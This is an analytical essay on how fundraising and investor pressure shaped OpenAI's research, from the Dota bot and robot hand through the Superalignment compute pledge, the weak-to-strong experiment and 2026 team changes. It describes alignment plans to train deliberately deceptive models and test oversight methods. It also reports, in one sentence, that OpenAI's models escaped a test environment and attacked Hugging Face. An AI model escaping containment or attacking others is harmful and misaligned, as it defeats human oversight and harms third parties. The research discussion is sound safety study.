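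Much of the demand came from Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. OpenAI was training a bot to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, though the bot was still playing a simplified one-on-one version. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times as large.

In July Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer memo, "The business of building AGI". He asked to expand the cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost another $5 million to $6 million. He wrote that spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI. The first item on his list of what OpenAI needed was to have the best AI results every year.

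"Increased funding needs will come lockstep with increased magnitude of results", he wrote, meaning that bigger results would cost more, not that they would bring in money. In the memo, he treated the year's projects as what the existing hardware could support and said the next year's would depend mainly on how much compute the lab could get.

Sutskever was writing to a donor, so he had a reason to stress the need for hardware. But he also cited recent experiments at Google and Facebook that had used far more computing than usual, and a year earlier he had expressed the opposite view in emails the same donor read. A change in scientific opinion therefore seems to have prompted the search for much larger sums.

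### The Dota win as a milestone

In mid-July Brockman and Musk agreed to announce the Dota result around The International, the game's annual championship, and Musk suggested a match against the best player on the winning team. At the same meeting they discussed whether OpenAI should remain a non-profit. A week later, Sutskever reported progress on the bot in a research update and listed "designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks, along with merger talks with the chip start-up Cerebras.

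On August 11, 2017, the bot beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches. Musk wrote that night: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The win set off negotiations about a new company, an idea that was already at least a month old. By the end of August, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much. Shivon Zilis, their go-between with Musk, said $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them.

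The talks collapsed over who would control the company, a dispute that no further research result could have settled. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk's terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI. Musk, the lab's largest donor, replied that he would no longer fund OpenAI until they had made a firm commitment to stay. His threat came less than six weeks after the lab's most successful demonstration.

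Brockman still expected demonstrations to help raise money. In private notes from November 2017 about how the lab might raise funds without Musk, he wrote the hypothesis "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". The robot hand was a project to manipulate objects such as a Rubik's cube, and "5v5" was the full Dota game. These notes are the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders treated public results as fundraising milestones, because Brockman wrote them at the time and apparently for himself.

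According to the next lines, the lab needed no more than $150 million for 2018, and "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". A shortage of money wasn't yet holding back the research, but Brockman worried about paying for the much larger experiments he expected later.

It is harder to tell whether fundraising led the lab to choose Dota. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who ran the robotics team, discussed the choice in a 2021 Weights & Biases interview, *What could make AI conscious?*. He thought Musk had suggested the game, and said the aim was to pick something so complicated that progress would be "undeniable". Researchers had spent years teaching simulated figures to walk without getting the results to work in reality, whereas Dota had human experts who would try hard to beat the bot. That is a scientific reason for wanting a public contest, though it would also impress a donor.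 Zaremba denied that anyone at OpenAI chose projects for publicity.

### Microsoft declines to pay for the next stage

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, congratulated Altman on the day of the Dota win. Later that August, Altman asked Nadella for computing worth about $300 million at list prices for the five-against-five project. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the internal emails that followed. One executive calculated that the deal would lose Microsoft about $150 million, which made it a "non-starter". OpenAI was already using the earlier discounted computing twice as fast as planned.

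Microsoft also disliked the research. Its marketing staff understood that the company did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, suggested to Brockman that the two companies work on AI that extends human abilities, but sensed little interest. Altman offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox games business in exchange for more support for Dota. The Xbox team liked the idea but wouldn't pay for the $35 million to $50 million of computing involved.

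OpenAI bought computing from Google instead and carried on with Dota, although Microsoft, a possible funder, had suggested working on collaboration with humans. This is limited evidence against the idea that OpenAI adjusted its research to suit possible funders, because Microsoft objected mainly to the cost, and nothing in the emails suggests that it would have covered the loss if OpenAI had agreed to change direction.

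The episode also shows that a milestone can impress a funder without persuading them to pay. In January 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, acknowledged that OpenAI was gaining credibility very quickly among AI researchers, but complained that it treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

### From donations to capped returns

OpenAI's leaders spent the winter looking for another source of money. They considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which they thought could raise $10 billion. Altman reported in January 2018 that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about possible unintended effects. By the end of the month, Musk had turned against the plan and OpenAI's leaders had lost enthusiasm for it.

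On January 31 Musk warned that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a three-year plan to build custom hardware, a massive data centre and a software team "mixing between algorithm development, public demonstrations, and safety". He listed demonstrations as a separate kind of work, and he also used them to judge the lab's record. He counted two major demonstrations of working systems in the field over the previous five years, one by DeepMind and one by OpenAI, and said OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers.

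The plan included work on safety. Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and said that keeping it would require increasing effort on safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He thought the lab was on course to solve safety in broad strokes within three years. A reputation for safety could also help OpenAI attract supporters. The emails don't show how much compute or staff time the safety work received.

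On the same day Karpathy, by then at Tesla, gave Musk a bleaker view. He said OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach Google's scale on its existing funding. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute. He thought a for-profit company would attract investment, but that building a product would take attention from research and "the investors might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which Musk also wanted.

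OpenAI refused, and Musk left its board in February. Altman then worked on a company whose investors' returns would be capped. In March Zilis told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested at a cap of 50 times their investment, apparently "just for access reasons". They seem to have wanted to be close to the technology more than to profit from it.

Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." With two years of runway, OpenAI was in no immediate danger of closing, so the sums seemed urgent more because of competition with Google than because of the fear of running out of cash.

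OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 and said it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, partly in computing (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. The non-profit's board kept control of the company.

OpenAI promised in the announcement that "our day-to-day work is not changing", and robotics was still on the research agenda. OpenAI did not expect to work out how to earn a return until it had created safe AGI. A draft that Altman had sent to Musk stated that OpenAI had not managed to raise such sums as a non-profit and was open to licensing its technology in the meantime. The published version included neither statement.

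In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence. OpenAI kept the right to refuse to license any particular technology, according to Fortune (2019), and said it would sell licences only to fund its work on AGI.

Microsoft had declined to pay for Dota less than two years earlier, but it now had a different reason to invest. Scott had become "very, very worried" after examining the gap between Microsoft and Google in training models. Nadella later testified that he and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, was more promising than other approaches. According to GeekWire, Microsoft provided 85 percent of the money from OpenAI's investors, which gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure, payouts and mergers. GeekWire does not list choosing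 research projects among Microsoft's rights.

Seven months before the Microsoft deal, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was "making fast progress on language", so the investment rewarded existing work rather than persuading the lab to begin it. After the deal, however, OpenAI had a partner with a strong interest in language and much less reason to care about a robot hand.

### The Rubik's cube hand

In June 2017 Sutskever promised that within six months the robotics team would get a robot hand to do at least one of three tricks: solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls. The next month he said that the hand could solve the cube in simulation and that the physical robot would do the same in September. Altman was still planning to show the cube and the pen in early 2019.

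OpenAI showed the hand solving a Rubik's cube in October 2019, about two years late. The team had trained the model on the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. The best version succeeded only about 20 to 60 percent of the time, but it could cope with a glove on the hand or with some fingers tied together. The research was about moving the fingers. The model didn't work out which way to turn the faces of the cube, although most viewers may have thought it did.

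Impatient funders might have stopped this project in early 2018, when it had missed its first deadline and Musk was leaving. OpenAI continued it for more than two years after that, perhaps because its researchers believed in the method, or because solving a Rubik's cube was a result that anyone could understand.

Physical robots also made the work slow and expensive in ways that more compute couldn't fix. In Weights & Biases' *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Robotics*, OpenAI's Peter Welinder says that a model at the start of training pushed every motor to its maximum speed in different directions. The makers of the robot hand watched "in horror" because they ran it for only five minutes at a time, while OpenAI ran it all day.

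### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI decided to end its robotics research in October 2020, but the public learned of this only from Zaremba's interview the following summer. A spokesperson then told VentureBeat that other approaches led to faster progress, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI had moved the robotics team to other projects.

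Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. The team had hoped to make great progress with data its robots generated themselves. Meanwhile, work on language models had shown how much a model could learn from pretraining, the expensive first stage when it learns from huge amounts of existing text, and no comparable collection existed for robots. He estimated that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points". Powerful video models might eventually make up for the missing data, but they needed far more compute than text models and might be too large to control a robot in real time. He preferred to work on problems with only one or two such obstacles.

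He said that OpenAI would probably have continued the work if it had been a robotics company, and that he still believed "quite strongly" in the team's approach. This rules out the simplest alternative to a financial explanation, which is that the approach had failed.

VentureBeat suggested that the decision might reflect "economic realities". Robotics is expensive, and several well-known efforts had struggled. Rethink Robotics had closed, Honda had retired its Asimo robot, and Boston Dynamics had changed owners repeatedly. By contrast, Microsoft was already paying for language models. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, and Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to it that September, a month before OpenAI stopped its robotics work.

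The timing fits, but VentureBeat had no budget, memo or insider to support the suggestion. OpenAI was also probably not running out of cash. Altman's December 2018 estimate implied that the lab's money would last until about the end of 2020, and after he made it, the lab raised its first round from investors and signed the $1 billion deal with Microsoft.

Cost probably did matter in another way. "Cheaper IQ points" is an argument about how much progress a lab gets for its money, and even a lab with ample funds would want to put its researchers and compute where they achieve most. Zaremba's account and the financial one overlap, but they differ on whether OpenAI would have closed the team if no investor had cared about language models. Zaremba's reasons suggest that it would have, since they concern the route to AGI and not sales. But he gave them months after the closure, as a leader of a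 company that depended on Microsoft.

The evidence that an investor's wishes were shaping OpenAI's goals is much stronger after the robotics decision. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The next year, according to testimony by Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, Altman said the company had to reach $100 million in revenue for Microsoft to keep investing. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. No such target appears in the published emails about Dota or the robot hand.

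Robotics was capability work, and OpenAI dropped it in favor of a method its researchers had first developed for safety, so this is also not a clear case of capability research displacing safety research. Zaremba said the researchers wanted to teach models human values and found that the same training made the models more capable. The spokesperson mentioned only the faster progress when explaining the decision.

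Oitzman (2021) reported in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* that Zaremba said OpenAI might resume robotics research once video models were powerful enough. By 2024 the company was hiring for a new robotics team. Models had become much better at handling images and video by then, which supports Zaremba's explanation, but OpenAI also had far more money to spend on projects that might take years to pay off.

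## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute for alignment research

Reinforcement learning with human feedback, which OpenAI came to prefer to robotics, relies on people to tell good outputs from bad ones. It worked well for ChatGPT, but OpenAI's alignment researchers expected it to fail once models did things that people couldn't check. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether it is safe to run. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to solve this problem for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Sutskever, by then the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

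In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI called its Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that it was much more than three times what OpenAI had been investing in alignment. OpenAI closed the team less than eleven months after the announcement.

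### The plan to automate alignment research

The Superalignment team wanted to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it could be trusted, and then run it on a huge amount of compute to work out how to align a superintelligence, which the team did not expect people to do by themselves. Other teams at OpenAI were already making models more capable, so Superalignment's job was to make sure the AI researcher could be trusted.

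That job had three parts. First, the team needed a way to train models on tasks people can't judge unaided. One idea, called scalable oversight, was to have a second model point out problems, because confirming a bug in code is easier than finding it. The team also wanted to know whether a model trained only on answers people could check would behave well when they couldn't check its answers. Second, the team needed to validate the trained model by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Third, it planned to deliberately train some deceptive models and see whether its methods caught them.

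Leike gave the podcaster Daniel Filan a timetable in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team should know which techniques to use by mid-2025, have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026 and reach its goal by mid-2027. He warned that the timetable depended on progress in capabilities. The team had tried using GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for alignment research and found that it was "just not very useful".

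Leike expected alignment to need a lot of compute because, as in capability research, simple ideas often work much better at a larger scale. With more compute, an AI assistant could check answers more thoroughly, and an automated tool could examine every part of the largest model. The automated researcher would need the most, since running it more would get more research done. But Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale yet. The plan therefore needed much less compute in its first year than in its last.

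The launch of ChatGPT had already changed how OpenAI divided its alignment work. Before the launch, half of the alignment team worked on OpenAI's current models and half on problems that future models might have. Leike told Filan that the work on current models had since moved to product teams and grown to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The Superalignment team took over the work on future models. This fits the argument that a commercial lab finds it easiest to fund safety research that also improves the product.

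### What 20 percent could mean

OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had secured. Leike told Wiblin that the 20 percent applied to all the compute the company could use at the time and all it had ordered. It was still unclear how to turn that into a yearly budget. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate it. The source gave three possible readings, and a hypothetical total of 100,000 GPUs shows how much they differ.

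| Reading of the pledge | GPUs in each of years 1 to 3 | GPUs in year 4 | Total over four years (GPU-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 percent every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 percent for three years, then the rest | 2,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

The totals differ because "compute" can mean either chips or time on chips. If it means chips, OpenAI promised the use of a fifth of them for all four years. If it means time, OpenAI promised a fixed amount, equal to one year's use of a fifth of its chips, and could choose when to provide it. In that case, OpenAI could give the team a tenth of what it expected in the first year without breaking the promise, and nobody could say the company had broken it until July 2027.

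The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's supply grew tenfold, 20,000 GPUs would fall from 20 percent of the total to 2 percent. When Wiblin raised this concern, Leike answered that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, not with spending on capabilities.

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team compute in a sentence of an announcement. It gave no schedule and published no total, and no outsider was entitled to see the accounts. Amazon and Google, by contrast, wrote amounts and conditions into their later investments in AI labs.

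### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

OpenAI's managers allocated its compute through a budget they reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning GPUs beyond their team's budget. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that its budget never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

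Leike had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that the team would get more than the promised 20 percent if it had a good plan for using the extra compute.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who know a team's work well may share its grievances. They also had a reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

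A more exact figure appeared two years later. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based partly on memos by OpenAI staff. According to Tech Brew, the investigation put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That would break the pledge if OpenAI had promised 20 or 5 percent every year, but not if most of the compute was due in the fourth year.

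The size of the shortfall depends on which total the percentage is measured against. If OpenAI's supply had doubled since July 2023, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would equal 2 to 4 percent of the old one, still well below 20 percent. If the figure counts chips, old hardware makes the shortfall worse, because older chips do less work per hour.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team still produced substantial research in its first six months. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) examines whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a much stronger model. No superhuman model existed, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

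The researchers first trained the small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They trained the large model on those flawed labels, and trained a copy of it on correct answers to find out how well it could do. Their main measure was how much of the gap between the small model's score and this best case the large model closed. If the small model scores 60 percent, the best case is 90 percent and the large model trained on flawed labels scores 75 percent, it has closed half of the gap.

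The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about 10 million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles and reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer). The large models beat their supervisors almost every time. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to reward GPT-4 for keeping its confident answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's labels, it closed nearly 80 percent of the gap.

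In chess, large models closed more than 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was only somewhat weaker, but almost none when it was very weak. Using a series of intermediate-sized models, each teaching the next, helped.

In reward modelling, large models usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap. Training them first on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The weak result on reward modelling is the most worrying one for alignment, because OpenAI used reward models to train ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

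Even the good results may be too optimistic. A superhuman model trained on human writing would be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to copy its human supervisors' mistakes. GPT-4 was not similarly trained to imitate small models. Its pretraining data also probably contained material close to many of the test questions, whereas nobody has written down the knowledge that a superhuman model would have.

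The experiment suited a team with little compute. It used models that OpenAI had already pretrained, and Burns and colleagues write that other researchers can repeat it without expensive models and that it gives quick results because it needs no human labeling. It resembles the early-result project in the two-project illustration. Despite the shortage, the team still had some access to OpenAI's largest model, GPT-4, which served as the strongest student.

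Burns and colleagues left several harder tests for later. They did not use their reward models to train a chatbot and see whether it learned to exploit the models' errors. To check that human supervisors gave similar results, they also suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, a test that would have depended more on recruiting children than on having GPUs.

The automated alignment researcher, by far the largest part of the plan, never ran at the intended size, so the team couldn't test its full set of methods on such a system or use large numbers of copies to speed up research. The effect of the compute shortage on the other parts is less clear. One of Kahn's sources said it blocked the team's "more ambitious ideas", but Kahn does not say what those ideas were. Before the pledge, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations of every neuron in GPT-2, and Leike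 hoped to learn something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4. He considered the existing explanations poor, so the method needed improvement as well as more compute.

The team closed more than a year before its deadline for choosing techniques and about two years before its deadline for building the automated researcher, and GPT-4 wasn't good enough to serve as one. The unfinished parts of its plan are therefore weaker evidence of a compute shortage than its refused requests for compute.

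### The end of the team and OpenAI's later reading

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and said he regretted his part. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never came back to work and had no further role in the team.

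Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) quotes him saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other work.

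Leike's statement is the best evidence of a shortage, because he ran the team and complained under his own name as he left. He said the team was "sometimes" short of compute, which is a milder claim than Kahn's sources made.

Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach based on "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI preferred testing models under development to researching how to make much more powerful ones safe.

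In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute safety research actually received (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would keep its promise, so he did not have to give a figure. According to NDTV, Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its compute "to safety efforts across the entire company".

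This reading is partly fair. OpenAI wrote in its original announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", and two weeks later Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined that Superalignment might develop a method and that another team, better at scaling, might use most of the compute. So a small budget for Superalignment doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

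But Altman also changed what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI promised it for aligning superintelligence, and described the team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If all safety work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI can include the monitoring and training it needs to sell ChatGPT, much of which it would have done without a pledge. Counting all safety work also doesn't explain why OpenAI's leaders kept refusing requests from the team it had called its main bet on the problem. OpenAI could answer these objections by publishing how much compute other teams spent on aligning superintelligence.

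### Why the team didn't get its compute

Leike's complaint about "shiny products" suggests that the compute went to products. ChatGPT had made OpenAI a consumer company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, described a similar shift towards products in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He estimated that the staff working on AGI safety had fallen that year from about 30 to 16.

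However, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent far more in 2024 on compute for research than on serving customers. Most of the compute that the team didn't get could therefore have gone to research on new models. Commercial pressure may still have been the cause, since those models would later become products, but OpenAI would have been choosing among research projects rather than responding to a sudden rush of users.

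The link to fundraising is indirect. Neither Leike nor Kahn's sources blamed a shortage of cash or an investor's demand. But OpenAI needed revenue partly to keep Microsoft investing, as Murati's testimony about the $100 million target shows. Better models brought in revenue, but a project due to deliver in 2027 could not help meet that need.

The board crisis is a more specific explanation. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after the crisis, and his sources said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for its share. If so, the team's compute budget depended more on one person's standing with the other leaders than on OpenAI's public promise.

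One source disagreed, saying the shortage had affected the team from the start. Both accounts can be true if the team was short of compute in the summer of 2023 and even shorter by the winter. Kokotajlo's concerns about OpenAI's culture also began before the crisis, and the rift between Sutskever and Altman was older still. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and so since before the pledge. The crisis therefore probably worsened the shortage without causing it. The team's quarterly budgets before and after November 2023 would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them.

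OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted the research. Filan raised with Leike the common objection that an AI able to do alignment research would need to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how models deceive people, so making it safe might already require solving most of the problem. Leike gave the reasonable but untested answer that the AI could work on small, well-defined tasks and only had to help align a slightly better successor, not a superintelligence.

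The team's results gave a sceptic some support, since the weak-to-strong method did worst on reward modelling. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later proved that the strong model's errors depend heavily on the quality of the weak one, and warned that too much training makes the strong model copy the weak model's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues had already reported the copying problem and presented their methods as a proof of concept. Weak early results in a four-year project were a reason to improve the methods before scaling them up, and the team needed compute for those improvements too.

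Altman's views are better evidence of doubt. According to Tech Brew, he told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, though he may have thought differently in 2023. Kahn's sources did not say that anyone refused a request because the science was poor. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI also let some former team members continue similar projects elsewhere in the company. Its leaders had therefore not rejected the whole subject.

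Leike moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, where he led a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and the automated alignment researcher. Like OpenAI, Anthropic depended on investors and had to compete for customers, so those pressures alone don't force a lab to give up this research.

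## OpenAI in 2025 and 2026: narrowing research before a stock market listing

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting much better at writing code. Over the next twelve months, while preparing to list on the stock market, OpenAI closed its video app, reorganised several research and safety teams, and told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it.

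By early 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and about 800 million people used ChatGPT.

### Requests for compute credits

Researchers at OpenAI have to ask senior executives for compute "credits" to start a project. Executives had recently refused many requests from people who didn't work on large language models, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times that drew on ten current and former employees. Other researchers got too little compute to find out whether their ideas worked.

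Giving a project too little compute can be worse than giving it none. In the two-project illustration, an investor who pays only $4 million of the $10 million first stage loses the money and learns nothing. Researchers with too little compute likewise have no results to support their next request, and managers can reasonably prefer a project that has results. A lab can therefore underfund a line of research without anyone deciding that it is a bad idea.

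The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee said there was in theory "some willingness to do other kinds of research", but getting resources for it was very hard.

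Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and includes hundreds of projects that came from researchers themselves.

Chen and the unhappy researchers could both be right, because a lab could spend most of its compute on long-term questions and very little on alternatives to language models. Chen linked the long-term work to a plan for an automated researcher, which would presumably be developed from language models.

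Taken literally, though, Chen's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that research and development of every kind used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Both could be true only if nearly every experiment counted as long-term. He may have meant most of the research compute, or the split may have changed by 2026, but he gave no figures.

The former employees mostly blamed competition. One described "a crazy, cut-throat race" in which companies wanted the best model every quarter and so kept to familiar methods. The Financial Times added that OpenAI had to convince investors it would earn enough to justify its valuation, but didn't report that any investor had asked it to drop a project. Jenny Xiao, a venture capitalist and former OpenAI researcher, thought having the best model mattered less than having hundreds of millions of users. Investors who agree with her have little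 reason to care which research OpenAI does, as long as people keep using ChatGPT.

### Jerry Tworek and continual learning

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. He had led its work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing earlier skills. Training on new material tends to damage those skills, so labs usually train a model, release it and later replace it with another. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that he had asked for more compute and staff, that OpenAI's leaders had refused, and that the dispute had ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist.

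The financial explanation is that OpenAI needed a better ChatGPT within months, while a new way of learning might take years to outperform an ordinary language model. Executives were also turning down many other requests from outside the main line of research. Tworek left the month after the code red.

But people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. A chief scientist who thinks an approach is unlikely to work should hesitate to give it much compute, however rich the lab is. If Pachocki objected only to Tworek's approach, he may have been willing to support a different approach to continual learning.

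The two explanations overlap, as they did in Zaremba's account of the end of robotics. Pachocki's scientific view may explain why Tworek's project ranked below others, and the shortage of compute may explain why that ranking left it with so little compute. A lab with twice the compute might have funded the project despite its chief scientist's doubts.

There is no public information on whether OpenAI backed a different approach to continual learning after Tworek left, or whether its leaders would have agreed to his request in a quarter when they had compute to spare. Knowing either would help explain why they refused. If Tworek succeeds elsewhere, his success will be evidence that the idea was sound, but it won't explain OpenAI's decision.

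Tworek's project and robotics were both capability research, so OpenAI's narrowing seems to reflect commercial pressure against slow, unusual work of any kind more than a choice of capabilities over safety.

Andrea Vallone's departure is harder to explain that way. She led research on model policy, and two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She moved to Anthropic in January and did not comment. Her work concerned a product already in use, so slow results were probably not the main problem. A more likely difficulty is that attached users are also loyal customers, but this is a guess, since only a few people have described the job.

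### The end of Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would shut down the Sora app, which it had launched the previous September. Sora had topped Apple's App Store charts and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45 percent by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The app also used a lot of compute.

A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* interprets Sora's closure as preparation for a listing. Sora was unprofitable, and closing it freed compute and reduced the risk of copyright disputes and complaints about fake videos of public figures. These would be good reasons to close a shrinking app even if OpenAI had no plans to list.

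The closure also ended a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands. A lab close to running out of cash would have found $1 billion hard to give up, but it would have covered only about two weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn. In February, the company had expected to burn $25 billion during 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

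OpenAI kept the research team. A spokesperson told Axios that the team would continue to work on world simulation, meaning models of how objects move and interact, to advance robotics, a use that Zaremba had foreseen in 2021. Keeping this slower research after dropping the product is evidence that OpenAI wasn't cutting everything without quick revenue. How much compute the team received afterwards isn't public.

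At the same staff meeting, OpenAI announced that Altman would hand oversight of safety to Chen and of security to Brockman. Axios, citing The Information, reported that this would let Altman focus on raising capital and securing data centres. Chen, who also oversees research, may understand the safety work better than Altman did, but he also has to deliver the next model.

### Changes to the science and safety teams

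OpenAI broke up two smaller groups in the first half of 2026. In February it dissolved its mission alignment team, which worked on explaining the company's mission to staff and the public, and reassigned its members. In April it folded its science team, which had been developing AI tools for scientists, into other research groups. These reassignments don't show that the teams' work ended or that money was the reason.

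The change to the preparedness team mattered more, because its job was to work out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

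Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for separate kinds of risk, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin argued in the original article, written before the denial, that no single team could now see all the risks together. Jain's role partly answers that worry because one person still receives all the information, but she may not have a group whose main job is to combine it.

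Constantin also reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a listing. That would link the change to investors, but nobody appears to have lost a job, and there are no figures to suggest that the work received less money or compute. The change is weak evidence that financial pressure reduced safety research at OpenAI, and somewhat better evidence that a company preparing to list will simplify how it organises that research.

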